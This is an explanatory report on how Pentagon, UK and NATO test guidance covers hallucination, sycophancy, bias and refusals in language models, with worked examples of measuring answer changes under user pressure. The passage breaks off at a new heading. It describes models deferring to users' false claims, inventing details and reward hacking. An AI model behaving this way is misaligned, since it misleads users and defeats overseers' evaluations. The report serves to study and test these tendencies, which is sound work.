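# How defense AI test guidance treats hallucination, sycophancy, bias and value conflicts in language models

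## Behavioral risks and the difference between testing accuracy and testing tendencies

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text. It can answer a question or summarize a report, generating its reply a fragment at a time. Many current models also call other software or carry out a series of tasks as agents. Language models are one kind of generative AI, the broader family of systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code. Armed forces have begun to give AI tools to office staff. In December 2025, DefenseScoop published a photograph of a poster in the Pentagon that announced a new AI tool and urged employees to use it.

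Several militaries have written guidance on testing AI. In the United States, the guidance comes from the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The DoD has also used the title Department of War (DoW) since September 2025. NIST is a Department of Commerce agency that writes for users in every sector. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) sets rules for its own projects, and NATO, the military alliance to which both countries belong, publishes a strategy and principles for its members.

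The obvious measure of a system that identifies tanks in satellite images is how often it is right. Language models can give wrong answers too, and they also have tendencies, such as inventing details, shifting toward the user's opinion, favoring one group or view, and refusing certain tasks. A model can score very well on a list of questions and still have any of these tendencies, because the questions never create the situations that reveal them.

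### Four behavioral risks

A behavioral risk is the risk of harm from how a model tends to respond, rather than from a lack of skill. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call these systematic tendencies "propensities" ("dispositions" means the same thing) and distinguish them from capabilities. Their example is a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but biased by gender or age when it assigns responsibilities. It can find the best roster when those factors are absent but keeps missing it when they are present, and more skill at rostering would not help.

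Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the source does not support. For example, a model's summary of six patrol reports might mention a closed bridge that appears in none of them. NIST calls this confabulation. Official definitions differ on whether it is a defect in an answer or a tendency of the model.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth. For example, a model that would otherwise calculate a fuel shortfall for a convoy's return leg might agree with a logistics officer who says there is plenty. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, describe factual sycophancy as deference to a user's false beliefs. It is hard to catch in daily use because it appears when the user is mistaken but confident, and therefore least likely to check.

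Bias is a systematic skew. A model that summarizes personnel files might describe men as "outstanding" and women with the same records as "capable". A single pair of files could differ by chance, so showing bias requires finding the same pattern across many pairs, such as several hundred. Defense documents use the word for statistical error, unfairness between groups, human misjudgment and political slant, so a requirement to "test for bias" can refer to several different tests.

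The last risk, value conflict, occurs when a lawful military task clashes with the values or usage limits that a developer has built into a model. For example, a model might refuse to explain how insurgents hide roadside bombs to an instructor who wants to teach a squad to spot them. Calling this a value conflict doesn't settle whether the model should have refused. The developer may have good reasons for the limit, and a model usually can't verify that the user is a soldier. But a commander who plans to rely on the model needs to know beforehand which tasks it will refuse.

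Hallucination, sycophancy, bias and value conflicts are problems in the model, while over-reliance is a user's habit of accepting machine output without enough checking. Each kind of problem makes the other worse, but a study of how much officers trust a chatbot will not measure how often the chatbot agrees with their mistakes.

### A model that is 90% accurate

An accuracy metric measures the share of outputs that match a reference answer. DoD's (2024) manual for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions or classifications "over a specific dataset". It also defines precision as the share of the system's positive calls that are correct, such as the share of objects labeled as tanks that are tanks, and recall as the share of actual positives that the system finds, such as the share of real tanks it detects. All three depend on the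 dataset, so a test that uses only neutral questions measures performance only on neutral questions.

A dispositional test changes the conditions on purpose (who asks, what they believe, what is at stake) and measures how often a behavior appears.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between testing accuracy and testing tendencies. An army wants a model that answers questions about vehicle maintenance. Testers ask it 1,000 neutrally worded questions, and it answers 900 correctly. They then ask the same questions in fresh conversations, but this time the user first asserts a wrong answer. The model now answers 700 correctly, all of them among the original 900.

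| | Right after the user's false claim | Wrong after the user's false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when asked neutrally | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong when asked neutrally | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The model scores 90% on the neutral set, but it abandons 200 of its 900 correct answers when a user pressures it. A report that gave only the first figure would be accurate but would omit this tendency. The loss is 20 percentage points as a difference between the two accuracy scores, or 22% as a share of the answers that were originally correct. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a study of exercises with misleading hints, plots both absolute and relative decay. The relative figure is the better measure of the tendency.

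It matters that all 700 are among the original 900. If 100 of the 700 had come from questions the model first got wrong, perhaps through random variation between runs, the model would have kept only 600 of its 900 correct answers and dropped 300, a third of them. The accuracy scores would still be 90% and 70%. Testers therefore have to match answers question by question, because the two averages don't show how many correct answers the model dropped.

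*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses this matched design. Each model had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and the researchers counted the moves between categories. A move from correct to incorrect means that the model adopted the user's mistake. A move from correct to uncertain is weaker, because the model gives up the right answer without adopting the wrong one. If 50 of the 200 lost answers in the invented example had turned into "uncertain", the model would have abandoned 22% of its correct answers but adopted the user's error on only about 17%. Both numbers are useful because a fix that turned false agreement into hedging would lower only the second.

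A test with free-text answers needs a stricter rule for counting sycophancy, because a model can also switch to a third answer that nobody suggested. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, counts an answer as sycophantic only if it moves away from the truth and toward the user's error.

The test also needs a control, because some models change a few answers when asked the same neutral question twice. If 30 of the 900 answers changed this way, only about 170 of the 200 losses would be due to the user. It also helps to know which part of the user's message causes the losses. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the stance ("I think you are wrong") from the particular answer the user proposes, which earlier experiments usually combined. In its results, empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, but neither challenges nor plain repetition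 led them to correct wrong ones.

### Reading a rate with care

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which chat models dropped correct answers on 10% to 80% of items after pushback, depending on the model and the wording. The paper warns that the rate at which a model changes its answers reflects both how much weight it gives the user's claim and how firmly it held its original answer. A model that defers readily to users can therefore appear resistant to pushback if the tester picks easy questions. Testers can address this by drawing questions from the job the model will do, at the difficulty it will face there.

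A rate of zero would also be a bad sign, because users are often right. A model that plans a route should change it when a scout reports that the bridge is down. Shapira and her co-authors argue that this kind of updating is generally useful, and that sycophancy is a failure of it in which a user's assertion gets too much weight relative to the evidence. Their experiments suggest that some of the same internal components support both sycophancy and warranted updating, so training a model to be less sycophantic may also make it worse at taking correction. The researchers call for evaluations that measure both behaviors. In the maintenance example, testers would add a round in which the user supplies sound evidence, and count how many of the 100 wrong answers the model fixes.

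There is a formal version of this idea. In the usual statistical model of a test, more ability always raises the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace that rising curve with a hill:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the model's position on a scale of some tendency, such as risk aversion, and b₁ and b₂ are the lowest and highest positions that suit the task. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets its steepness, and A scales the peak of the combined curve to 1. The first σ lowers the chance of success when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. At b₁ and b₂, the chance of success is about one half. If b₂ goes to infinity, so that the model can't have too much of the tendency, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve.

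The researchers tried this on six families of models. Tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on tasks they had held back, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. This is decent evidence that tendencies can be measured in their own right. However, the researchers tested only four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, which is close to hallucination. They did not test sycophancy. They also used prompts to push the models in each direction, and a tendency induced by a prompt is easier to detect than one that comes from training.

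### The same model, refusing 1% or 26% of the time

Two military benchmarks show how much a model's measured tendency to refuse depends on the test conditions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models on military questions, including rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may use force), and reports accuracy and refusals separately. Average accuracy across 20 models ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) uses 221 realistic queries that US Army veterans wrote and that a model might classify as unsafe. The highest refusal rate on these queries was 98.2%.

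The choice of models does not explain the gap, because DeepSeek R1 is in both studies and refused 1.3% of the questions in one and 25.8% in the other. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries, and its average accuracy of 94.3% on *ARMOR 2025* gave no reason to expect that.

Neither refusal figure is a fair estimate for military work in general. FitzGerald's team chose queries that were likely to trigger refusals. The team works for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and argues for zero refusals, so the company benefits commercially if the problem looks large. The low figure, from *ARMOR 2025*, is an average over the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show that refusals tended to fall on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may engage a target or how they must handle detainees.

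The scoring method of FitzGerald and colleagues is useful even to readers who disagree with their aims. Software first looked for phrases typical of refusal, and a second language model then sorted the flagged replies into refusals based on safety or policy, generic deflections, and claims of not knowing. Blank replies, which probably came from filters outside the model, had their own category. An accuracy metric would mark all of these "not correct" and hide the difference between a gap in knowledge and a built-in limit, which need different fixes.

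### Who tests, and when

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two main stages of military testing. Contractors and the government carry out developmental testing, which gives feedback on a system's design before initial production or deployment. The government alone carries out operational testing, which evaluates whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment. In the Pentagon, the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering writes the policy for developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance and methods for testing AI.

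The 1,000-question comparison suits developmental testing because engineers can easily rerun it after every change to the model. An operational test would have real maintenance crews, with their own opinions and deadlines, use the model, and would show whether a false confirmation leads to a broken vehicle. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. But a realistic exercise can also miss sycophancy if the crews happen to be right that day, so the test plan needs to include users who are mistaken.

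### Must, should and voluntary

Whether anyone has to do this depends on the kind of document. GAO separates test policies, which require a course of action, from test guidance, which is generally not binding. The department's instruction on its own rulemaking (DoW, 2026) lists five types of official issuance: directives, instructions, manuals, directive-type memorandums and administrative instructions. Guidebooks and toolkits are not among them. Instructions set policy and assign responsibilities, and manuals give the procedures for carrying it out. The Secretary can also set policy outside this system by signed memorandum. A briefing slide from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, gives the rule of thumb that instructions and manuals cover what is required and guidebooks cover how to do it.

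The British MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually cited as JSP 936, uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which staff ought to apply as far as the context allows. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is intended for voluntary use, according to its companion volume on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues. A contract or an order can still make a voluntary text binding on a particular program.

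A document's type only partly determines what it requires, because a binding manual can contain optional sentences, and a "must" can require very little. For example, an official who must "consider" bias can comply without producing any measurements.

### Five questions for any test document

Five questions separate a document that makes someone test for a tendency from one that only mentions the problem.

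1. **Does it cover generative models?** Rules for image classifiers may exclude language models outright, or may include them on paper while offering methods that do not fit.
2. **Does it name the behavior?** A general demand for "reliable" output could in principle take in sycophancy. A tester who reads it is unlikely to think of scripting a user who is wrong.
3. **Does it define the behavior?** Two teams can both report that they tested for bias when one checked for skewed sampling and the other for political slant.
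4. **Does it oblige anyone to test for it?** This takes a binding verb, a responsible person or office, and an actual test. A duty to warn users or to list the risk in a file falls short.
5. **Does the test measure a rate under varied conditions, with a consequence for failing?** For the maintenance model, such a rule might require testers to report the share of correct answers that it abandons after a false claim, with the claim coming from a private in one round and a colonel in the next, and might bar the army from fielding any model above 5%. Without the limit, the 22% goes into an annex and the model goes into service.

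## The Pentagon's operational test manual, which excludes generative AI

The Pentagon's binding manual for the operational testing of AI does not cover language models. DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on December 9, 2024, covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Under paragraph 1.1.b, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding good results. Developers commonly use it in the later training of chat models, so many language models are excluded both as generative AI and for their use of reinforcement learning.

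According to the same paragraph, an update will follow when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. It gives no deadline, interim rule, or criteria for deciding when a procedure is mature.

Leaving generative AI out of the manual was probably better than including a misleading test for it. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labeled, because operational testing is most advanced there. A tester who has a photograph and the correct label can mark the model's answer right or wrong. If the Pentagon had applied the same procedures to chatbots in 2024, a program could have reported a percent-correct score and claimed compliance without ever finding out whether its model agrees with mistaken users.

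That argument has weakened since. Researchers can now measure how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, and FitzGerald's team has a workable way to sort refusals. These are laboratory methods, but a manual could require them as a first step. The exclusion also treats behaviors that testers can already measure the same as those they can't.

### What the manual requires of the systems it covers

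Take software that spots tanks in drone video. Its program needs a data plan, for which DoD's manual describes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Use | Source | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Real or synthetic data for the application | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Tracks learning and tunes settings | Same population as the training data | Developers, with access for testers |
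| Test | Measures the finished model's abilities and limits | May come from the same population | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance in realistic operations | No items in common with the other three | Testers only |

The independent test set matters most, because a developer who has seen it can tune the model to pass. The operational test agency, the government organization that plans and runs the test, must withhold this set from the developer. A "trusted agent" appointed by the program manager helps build and maintain it. The set uses existing material, such as defense planning scenarios, and mixes familiar conditions with new ones. If the developer trained a tank detector on clear desert footage, the testers might add snow and smoke.

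This safeguard is hard to apply to a language model. Testers can't confirm that a question is missing from the training data unless they can search that data, and developers of commercial models rarely release it. An Army repair manual posted online years ago, for example, may well be included. Test organizations are also supposed to seek contract terms that give them the model's architecture, its trained parameters and the developer's training methods. A program that rents access to a commercial chatbot would struggle to get any of this, which may be part of the reason the manual excludes generative AI.

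Each program also needs a master test plan, or a shorter test strategy that serves the same purpose. This document must include data cards, which describe how the developer collected and processed the data, and model cards, which describe the model's intended uses, limits and benchmark results. It must also include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and explain how the program will derive further metrics for its own mission.

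These metrics are easy to calculate for the tank detector. If the footage contains 100 tanks and the detector flags 80 objects, of which 60 are tanks, its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Their meaning is much less clear for a paragraph of advice about a fuel pump. Testers could split the paragraph into separate claims and calculate the share that a technical manual supports, which would be a kind of precision. To measure recall, they would need a complete list of what the answer should have contained.

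The manual's treatment of randomness doesn't fit language models well either. It requires testers to consider that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, but it doesn't require them to repeat questions to a finished model and count how many answers change.

### The best case for reading behavioral tests into it

A test planner could still borrow from the manual, since the exclusion doesn't forbid it. Several of the manual's provisions would help the planner find out whether the vehicle-maintenance model, which abandoned 200 of its 900 correct answers, is sycophantic.

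The independent test set must allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs", and a mechanic's false claim about a fuel pump is an erroneous input. The manual's examples of up-to-date methods include combinatorial testing, which tries the possible combinations of chosen input conditions. If the planner varied the user's rank (private, sergeant, colonel), the user's claim (none, correct, wrong) and the urgency (two levels), each question would have 18 versions, and the result would in effect be a dispositional test. The manual also suggests checking whether a dataset contains the combinations of features that occur in real operations. A question set in which colonels are always right would fail that check.

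The manual's provisions on emergent behavior are another possible basis for testing sycophancy. Tests of the whole system must include a "characterization of emergent behavior", which the glossary defines as unexpected behavior that nobody explicitly programmed and that arises from the interaction of simple components. Sycophancy arguably fits this definition. But the same sentence ties the requirement to a system that learns and changes its behavior in response to the data it encounters, and a language model can be sycophantic when first deployed, before learning anything from its users. A separate provision requires the test team to document unexpected or emergent behavior, but the team may not observe any sycophancy if its test scripts never include a user who is mistaken.

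Test agencies also have to collect data on how often a system "performed unintended tasks". This measure would suit an agent that is supposed to draft a parts order but also sends it. It fits sycophancy poorly, because a model that agrees with a mistaken mechanic is doing its assigned task of answering questions, but doing it badly. It fits refusals even less well, because a model that refuses performs no task.

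For refusals, the planner could use the provision on how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions. Testers could show 50 requests to instructors who have trained with the model, ask which ones it will refuse, and then run the requests. If the instructors expected three refusals and the model refused 12, the commander would learn that the unit doesn't understand the tool's limits. This measure would work less well for sycophancy, because crews may quickly learn that the model agrees with whatever they tell it. Its behavior would then be easy to predict but still harmful.

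Paragraph 4.1.b(1) comes closest to a real requirement. Test plans must account for conditions that may push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds", and planners must do this by identifying and prioritizing test cases. The paragraph gives data poisoning (the corruption of an AI system's data) and hallucinations as examples. It therefore uses binding language, assigns responsibility to an organization, requires an actual test and covers a known failure of language models. Realistic test conditions could also include a senior officer who is mistaken, which would test for sycophancy.

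The passage is odd, though, because it treats both data poisoning and hallucination as conditions that cause trouble, even though hallucination is something a model does rather than something that happens to it. The glossary also defines hallucination as a fault in generated content, although the manual excludes generative AI. Both may be left over from a draft with a wider scope.

### Why these provisions don't amount to a requirement

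Paragraph 1.1.b excludes systems that are purely language models, such as chatbots, from the manual, so paragraph 4.1.b(1) does not require anyone to test them for hallucination.

The exclusion is harder to apply to systems that combine generative AI with other models. A command post might use a program in which a language model writes up the results of an image classifier. DoD's manual covers the classifier, and it requires planners to consider each model in a system as well as their combined outcomes. A tester could argue that the written summary is part of the combined outcome, and the program manager could reply that it is out of scope because it comes from generative AI. The text supports both readings, so whether the summary gets tested may depend on who reviews the plan.

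Even if the manual covered generative AI, its provisions would leave too much to the planner. It refers to "quantified bounds" but sets none itself, and it mentions neither sycophancy nor refusals. If a program has set a limit of, say, 5% on the correct answers its model may abandon after a false claim, testers have a reason to probe that limit, but otherwise there is no bound to exceed. Two teams could therefore test the maintenance model and both claim to have followed the manual, even if one used 18 versions of each question and the other used 1,000 neutral questions and reported a score of 90%. A reviewer could press the second team for more metrics but would have no specific rule to cite.

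Other provisions are optional or concern different problems. Tests of the model on its own "may" include an evaluation of bias, which the glossary does not define. Test agencies must also evaluate systems against the Pentagon's five ethical principles, including that AI should be "equitable", but the manual refers them to the separate Responsible AI Toolkit for the specifics. Live fire tests must include data poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker tries to deceive the system, but sycophancy can cause harm without an attacker.

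### The rules that still apply to a language model

A language model that falls outside the AI manual can still need an operational test. The manual's parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), took effect on the same day as the manual. It covers systems that the Pentagon buys through its formal acquisition process, and its scope has no exception for generative AI. Operational tests must take place under realistic conditions, with trained operators using a version that represents the final product. The test agency writes a plan and a report for each test event.

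The instruction also calls for more dynamic follow-up testing of systems that evolve quickly, such as AI-enabled systems. Program managers must define what triggers a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. This is useful for language models because a developer may replace a model several times a year, and the new version may agree with users more than the old one did.

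The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has much more power over programs on the office's oversight list, which are expensive, attract a high level of interest from Congress or the department, or provide a critical warfighting capability. No operational test of a listed program can start until the director approves the test plan as adequate. The director also sends an independent report to the Secretary's office and the defense committees in Congress.

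So the director could reject a plan for testing a command-post chatbot if the plan didn't include users who are wrong about something. Under the current operational test rules, this is probably the most direct way to make a sycophancy test compulsory. But it depends on one official's judgment about a particular program, and an assistant that drafts office emails might never be put on the list.

The Department of Defense instruction also refers testers of AI-enabled systems to "DoDM 5000.97", but the AI manual is number 5000.101. This looks like a clerical error, and it makes little difference for language models, because the correct manual excludes them.

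A companion manual on software, *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024), covers software-intensive systems and software inside larger systems. Its scope also makes no exception for generative AI. The manual lists baseline tests for each phase from planning to daily operation. For the maintenance model, these would include functional tests, security tests, user acceptance tests, and load tests to check whether it can serve all its users at once. Test agencies must include trained users and evaluate the results of what those users do with the software.

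The list also includes regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that worked before. Under this requirement, a program could rerun its paired questions, one neutral and one containing a false claim, after every update. Ordinary regression tests often check for an exact output, but a language model can word a good answer in many ways, so testers would have to compare rates instead. They might find, for example, that the share of abandoned answers had risen from 22% to 30%.

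Software teams also write a definition of "done", the conditions that software must meet before it moves to the next stage. If a program included a 5% ceiling on abandoned answers, a sycophantic update would not qualify for release. But the manual lets each program decide what the definition contains, so a team can call a chatbot done without measuring sycophancy.

The manual's requirements on human-machine interaction mostly concern the user rather than the model. The master test plan must describe how testers will evaluate matters such as usability, workload and "user trust in the system".

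The type of purchase also affects the test. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a program on the software pathway must deliver its first version within a year of receiving funds and new capabilities at least yearly after that. The test agency sets the extent of the operational test based on how critical the software is to the mission, and the director approves that choice for programs on the oversight list. On the pathway for buying services, the test strategy focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on whether the service works with other systems. This pathway requires operational testing only if the purchase affects troops' ability to carry out their mission effectively. If two units used the same chatbot, then, only the one that bought it as software might get a test of how it behaves with real users.

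### A promised overhaul and a smaller test office

Nearly two years after the AI manual took effect, there is no sign of a revised version, though the evidence is indirect. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries as late as April 2026, lists the December 2024 version of the parent instruction and no later one. But the log's December 2024 entries omit the AI manual, so a revision of the manual might not appear there either.

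The test office plans to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals" with its partners, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). The stated aims include faster fielding, less duplication and more use of data from contractors' own tests. The report's introduction names AI, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and quantum technology as areas that testers must keep up with, but it doesn't mention generative AI or the manual's exclusion of it. An overhaul with these aims might add procedures for language models, or it might only shorten the existing ones.

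The office has fewer people to do this work. In the May 2025 memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop all functions that were redundant or not required by law, and limited it to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians and 12 military. The limits cut the total staff by 52% and the civilian staff by 63%, but add three military posts.

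Hegseth said the order would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). He appointed Carroll Quade, then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to make the cuts and perform the director's duties, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Quade was still "performing the duties" of the director when he signed the March 2026 annual report.

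The cuts matter for language models because this oversight depends on staff who read draft test plans and notice what is missing. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2024 records 65 approved test plans and 47 published reports. If 45 people had to do the work of 94, each would have about twice as much to do and less time to check whether a test script includes a user who is mistaken.

The order may also affect research on test methods, which the manual's promised update depends on. Freeman and Kerr (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, report on university research that the office sponsored, including work on a best-practices guide for testing AI. The order to drop whatever the law does not require could put such projects at risk, although it is unclear whether the cuts ended any work on language models. *The Impact of Generative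 AI on Test & Evaluation* (2025) argues that traditional testing must evolve to deal with hallucinations, bias and outputs that vary from run to run. In its chapter on resources, DOT&E urges the department to recruit, train and keep people with AI skills.

The 2026 annual report is more specific about the human side of testing. DOT&E wants to measure usability and operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and considers surveys "often the only means" of doing so. A survey of maintenance crews could reveal that a chatbot is slow or confusing, but would probably miss one that had agreed with a mechanic's wrong diagnosis, because the mechanic would still believe the diagnosis when answering.

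## Pentagon guidebooks for testing during development, and the assessment framework Congress ordered

Fixing a sycophantic model costs less before a unit depends on it, so development is the natural time to look for behavioral risks. The Department of Defense's main advice for that stage is its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The office that oversees developmental testing issued it in February 2025, two months after the operational test manual took effect. Unlike the manual, the guidebook covers generative AI, but it only describes the technology and leaves the problems of testing it to future editions.

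The description is a fair introduction. It defines generative AI as machine learning that "appears to mimic human outputs", names ChatGPT and Llama as examples, and offers sample prompts, including one for a Shakespearean sonnet about cheeseburgers. It also rightly points out that people often use these models for tasks their developers never explicitly trained them to do, which complicates testing. Testers may therefore need to find out which other tasks a model can handle reliably, as well as how well it does the assigned one, but this concerns the range of a model's skills rather than its tendencies.

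The guidebook's passage on performance lists generative models among the types that may need specialized metrics and refers the reader to a later section for details. That section covers supervised learning, unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabeled data) and reinforcement learning, but has no metrics for generative models.

### Hallucination and sycophancy are missing

| Term | Treatment in the February 2025 guidebook |
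|---|---|
| Generative AI | A definition and scattered mentions, with testing left to later editions |
| Large language model | A definition and remarks on size, but no test |
| Hallucination | Absent |
| Sycophancy | Absent |
| Bias | Skewed data, unfair outcomes for groups, and users' misplaced trust |
| Alignment | The match between what training rewards and what the mission needs |
| Emergent behavior | Behavior of a whole system that is hard to predict from its parts |

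The guidebook also has nothing on models that refuse lawful tasks. The closest it comes to discussing hallucination is a footnote on "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training data had too many giraffes. The natural remedy is to rebalance the data. A chatbot that invents a closed bridge might have a similar fault, but an army that rents the chatbot can't check how often bridges appear in its training data. Its testers would have to compare the summary with the patrol reports instead.

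Bias gets much more space. The glossary describes a model whose outputs "consistently give more favorable outcomes to some identifiable groups", which is a tendency rather than an isolated error. Bias is "unwanted" only if the people with a stake in the system neither intend nor desire it, so testers have no standard to test against until those people decide what they want. The recommended software, such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, helps analysts see whether a dataset is skewed toward certain populations. This would help with a table of promotion records but would be less useful for catching skewed wording in generated personnel summaries. The guidebook doesn't mention political slant.

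It also lists only four of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, omitting the one that AI should be equitable. Yet it refers to "the other four" principles after discussing the first, and the glossary counts avoiding unwanted bias as a principle. This suggests that someone cut the fifth principle from an earlier draft and did not update these passages. A tester who works from the list would have no principle that calls for a bias test.

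"Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety research, where it usually concerns whether a system pursues the goals people intend. The guidebook's example is a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will penalize missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. Testers should find out what the developers are maximizing and what incentives the contractor has, and warn the program manager about any mismatch.

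This advice is useful for language models, though the guidebook doesn't apply it to them. Suppose the Army pays a contractor according to how highly mechanics rate a maintenance chatbot. Mechanics may give better ratings to a chatbot that confirms their diagnoses, so the contract would reward sycophancy. A tester could spot that problem by reading the contract, before anyone runs the model. The guidebook also covers a related problem called reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training by exploiting a flaw in the reward but does badly in real use. The guidebook makes detecting reward hacking a key task for developmental testers of reinforcement learning models, which include many chatbots.

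The guidebook's definition of emergent behavior fits sycophancy better than the operational manual's does, because it treats the AI and its user as one system and includes unexpected interactions between them. It recommends characterizing such behavior when it occurs and keeping the data. But researchers have now documented sycophancy so thoroughly that testers can expect it, and they have no reason to wait for it to appear before testing for it.

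### Metrics for detectors, and a method that would suit chatbots

The metrics are mostly the familiar ones for classifiers, and the guidebook is good on their weaknesses. A program that always predicts "no terrorist attack" would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. Scores that combine two metrics have their own problem. The F1 score, a common summary of precision *P* and recall *R*, is their harmonic mean:

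F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The tank detector from the previous section had 75% precision and 60% recall, so its F1 score is about 67%. A second detector with 60% precision and 75% recall would get the same score. Among 100 tanks, the first finds 60 and raises 20 false alarms, while the second finds 75 and raises 50. A commander short of missiles may prefer the first, and one defending a bridge may prefer the second. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore asks testers to check that the metric reflects what troops value.

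These scores still measure only accuracy. Metamorphic testing comes much closer to measuring a tendency. Testers use it when they don't know the correct output for an input but do know how changing the input should affect the output. The change should either make no difference or alter the output in a known way. In one of the guidebook's examples, replacing a word with a synonym should not change a language processor's output.

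The guidebook takes the idea no further for chatbots, but a tester could write similar rules for all four behavioral risks.

| Risk | Change to the input | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Add a user's false claim | The answer stays the same |
| Hallucination | Remove the only patrol report that mentions a bridge | The bridge disappears from the summary |
| Bias | Change the gender in a personnel file | Only gendered words change |
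| Value conflict | Reword a lawful request without changing its purpose | The model still helps |

Testers could turn each rule into a dispositional test by running it on several hundred inputs and counting the violations. For sycophancy, they would also need the opposite rule, that the model should change a wrong answer when the user gives sound evidence.

Because the method needs no answer key, it can't distinguish a model that abandons a correct answer from one that swaps one mistake for another. It would also pass a model that gives the same invented part number every time. Answers can also change because machine learning models can be brittle, meaning that tiny changes in the input produce very different outputs, a problem the guidebook warns about repeatedly. To keep brittleness out of the sycophancy results, testers can again count only changes toward the user's error.

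The guidebook also recommends adversarial search, in which software uses each test result to choose the next input and home in on failures. This fits its advice to assess average and worst-case performance separately. Suppose a search finds 40 prompts that make the maintenance model agree that a cracked brake line is safe. Engineers would know what to fix, but because the software was looking for failures, a commander would still need a sample of realistic conversations to know how often the model gives in like this in normal use. Both results are useful, but a report that confused them could make the model look much worse or much better than it is.

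Some of the other techniques don't transfer well to language models. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a property, such as never entering a dangerous state. The guidebook cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, and notes that language models are orders of magnitude larger. Runtime assurance pairs a capable but unreliable model with a simpler, dependable one, and a monitor switches between them. The monitor might check whether an input is unlike anything in the training data. That could help a drone in unfamiliar weather, but a mechanic's mistaken claim about a fuel pump is an ordinary input, so the monitor wouldn't switch models.

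### The Chief Digital and AI Office's frameworks

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published its own test strategy frameworks in 2024. According to the summary in the Department of Defense guidebook, they cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance in realistic missions. The model framework bases the test strategy on the same three types of learning as the guidebook. Besides correctness, the qualities to test include bias, explainability, robustness and resilience, and the methods include red-teaming and metamorphic testing. The summary mentions neither hallucination nor sycophancy. The office covered generative AI separately in its Generative AI Toolkit.

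The framework on users is the most relevant here. It identifies 13 concepts that affect how well troops can use an AI system, and recommends a test for each. Under "objectivity", testers compare the accuracy and uncertainty of the system's information with what troops need, across operational conditions. If those conditions included a user's mistaken belief, this would test for sycophancy. The framework also recommends free-play exercises, in which unplanned behavior can appear, although the office acknowledges that no ready-made measure of such behavior exists. It recommends judging training quality with representative troops rather than engineers or "golden" crews, which is sensible because an expert crew might rarely give a chatbot a false diagnosis to agree with.

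Its test of trust is easier to misread. Trust is well calibrated when users' reliance on a system matches its performance. Suppose mechanics accept 90% of a chatbot's answers and 90% are correct. Their trust would look well calibrated even if they accepted nearly every answer that confirmed their own diagnosis and rejected many that contradicted it. If the chatbot were sycophantic, the answers they accepted most readily would be the ones most likely to be wrong. Testers would see this only if they recorded each mechanic's diagnosis before the mechanic asked the chatbot.

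### The guidebook on autonomous systems

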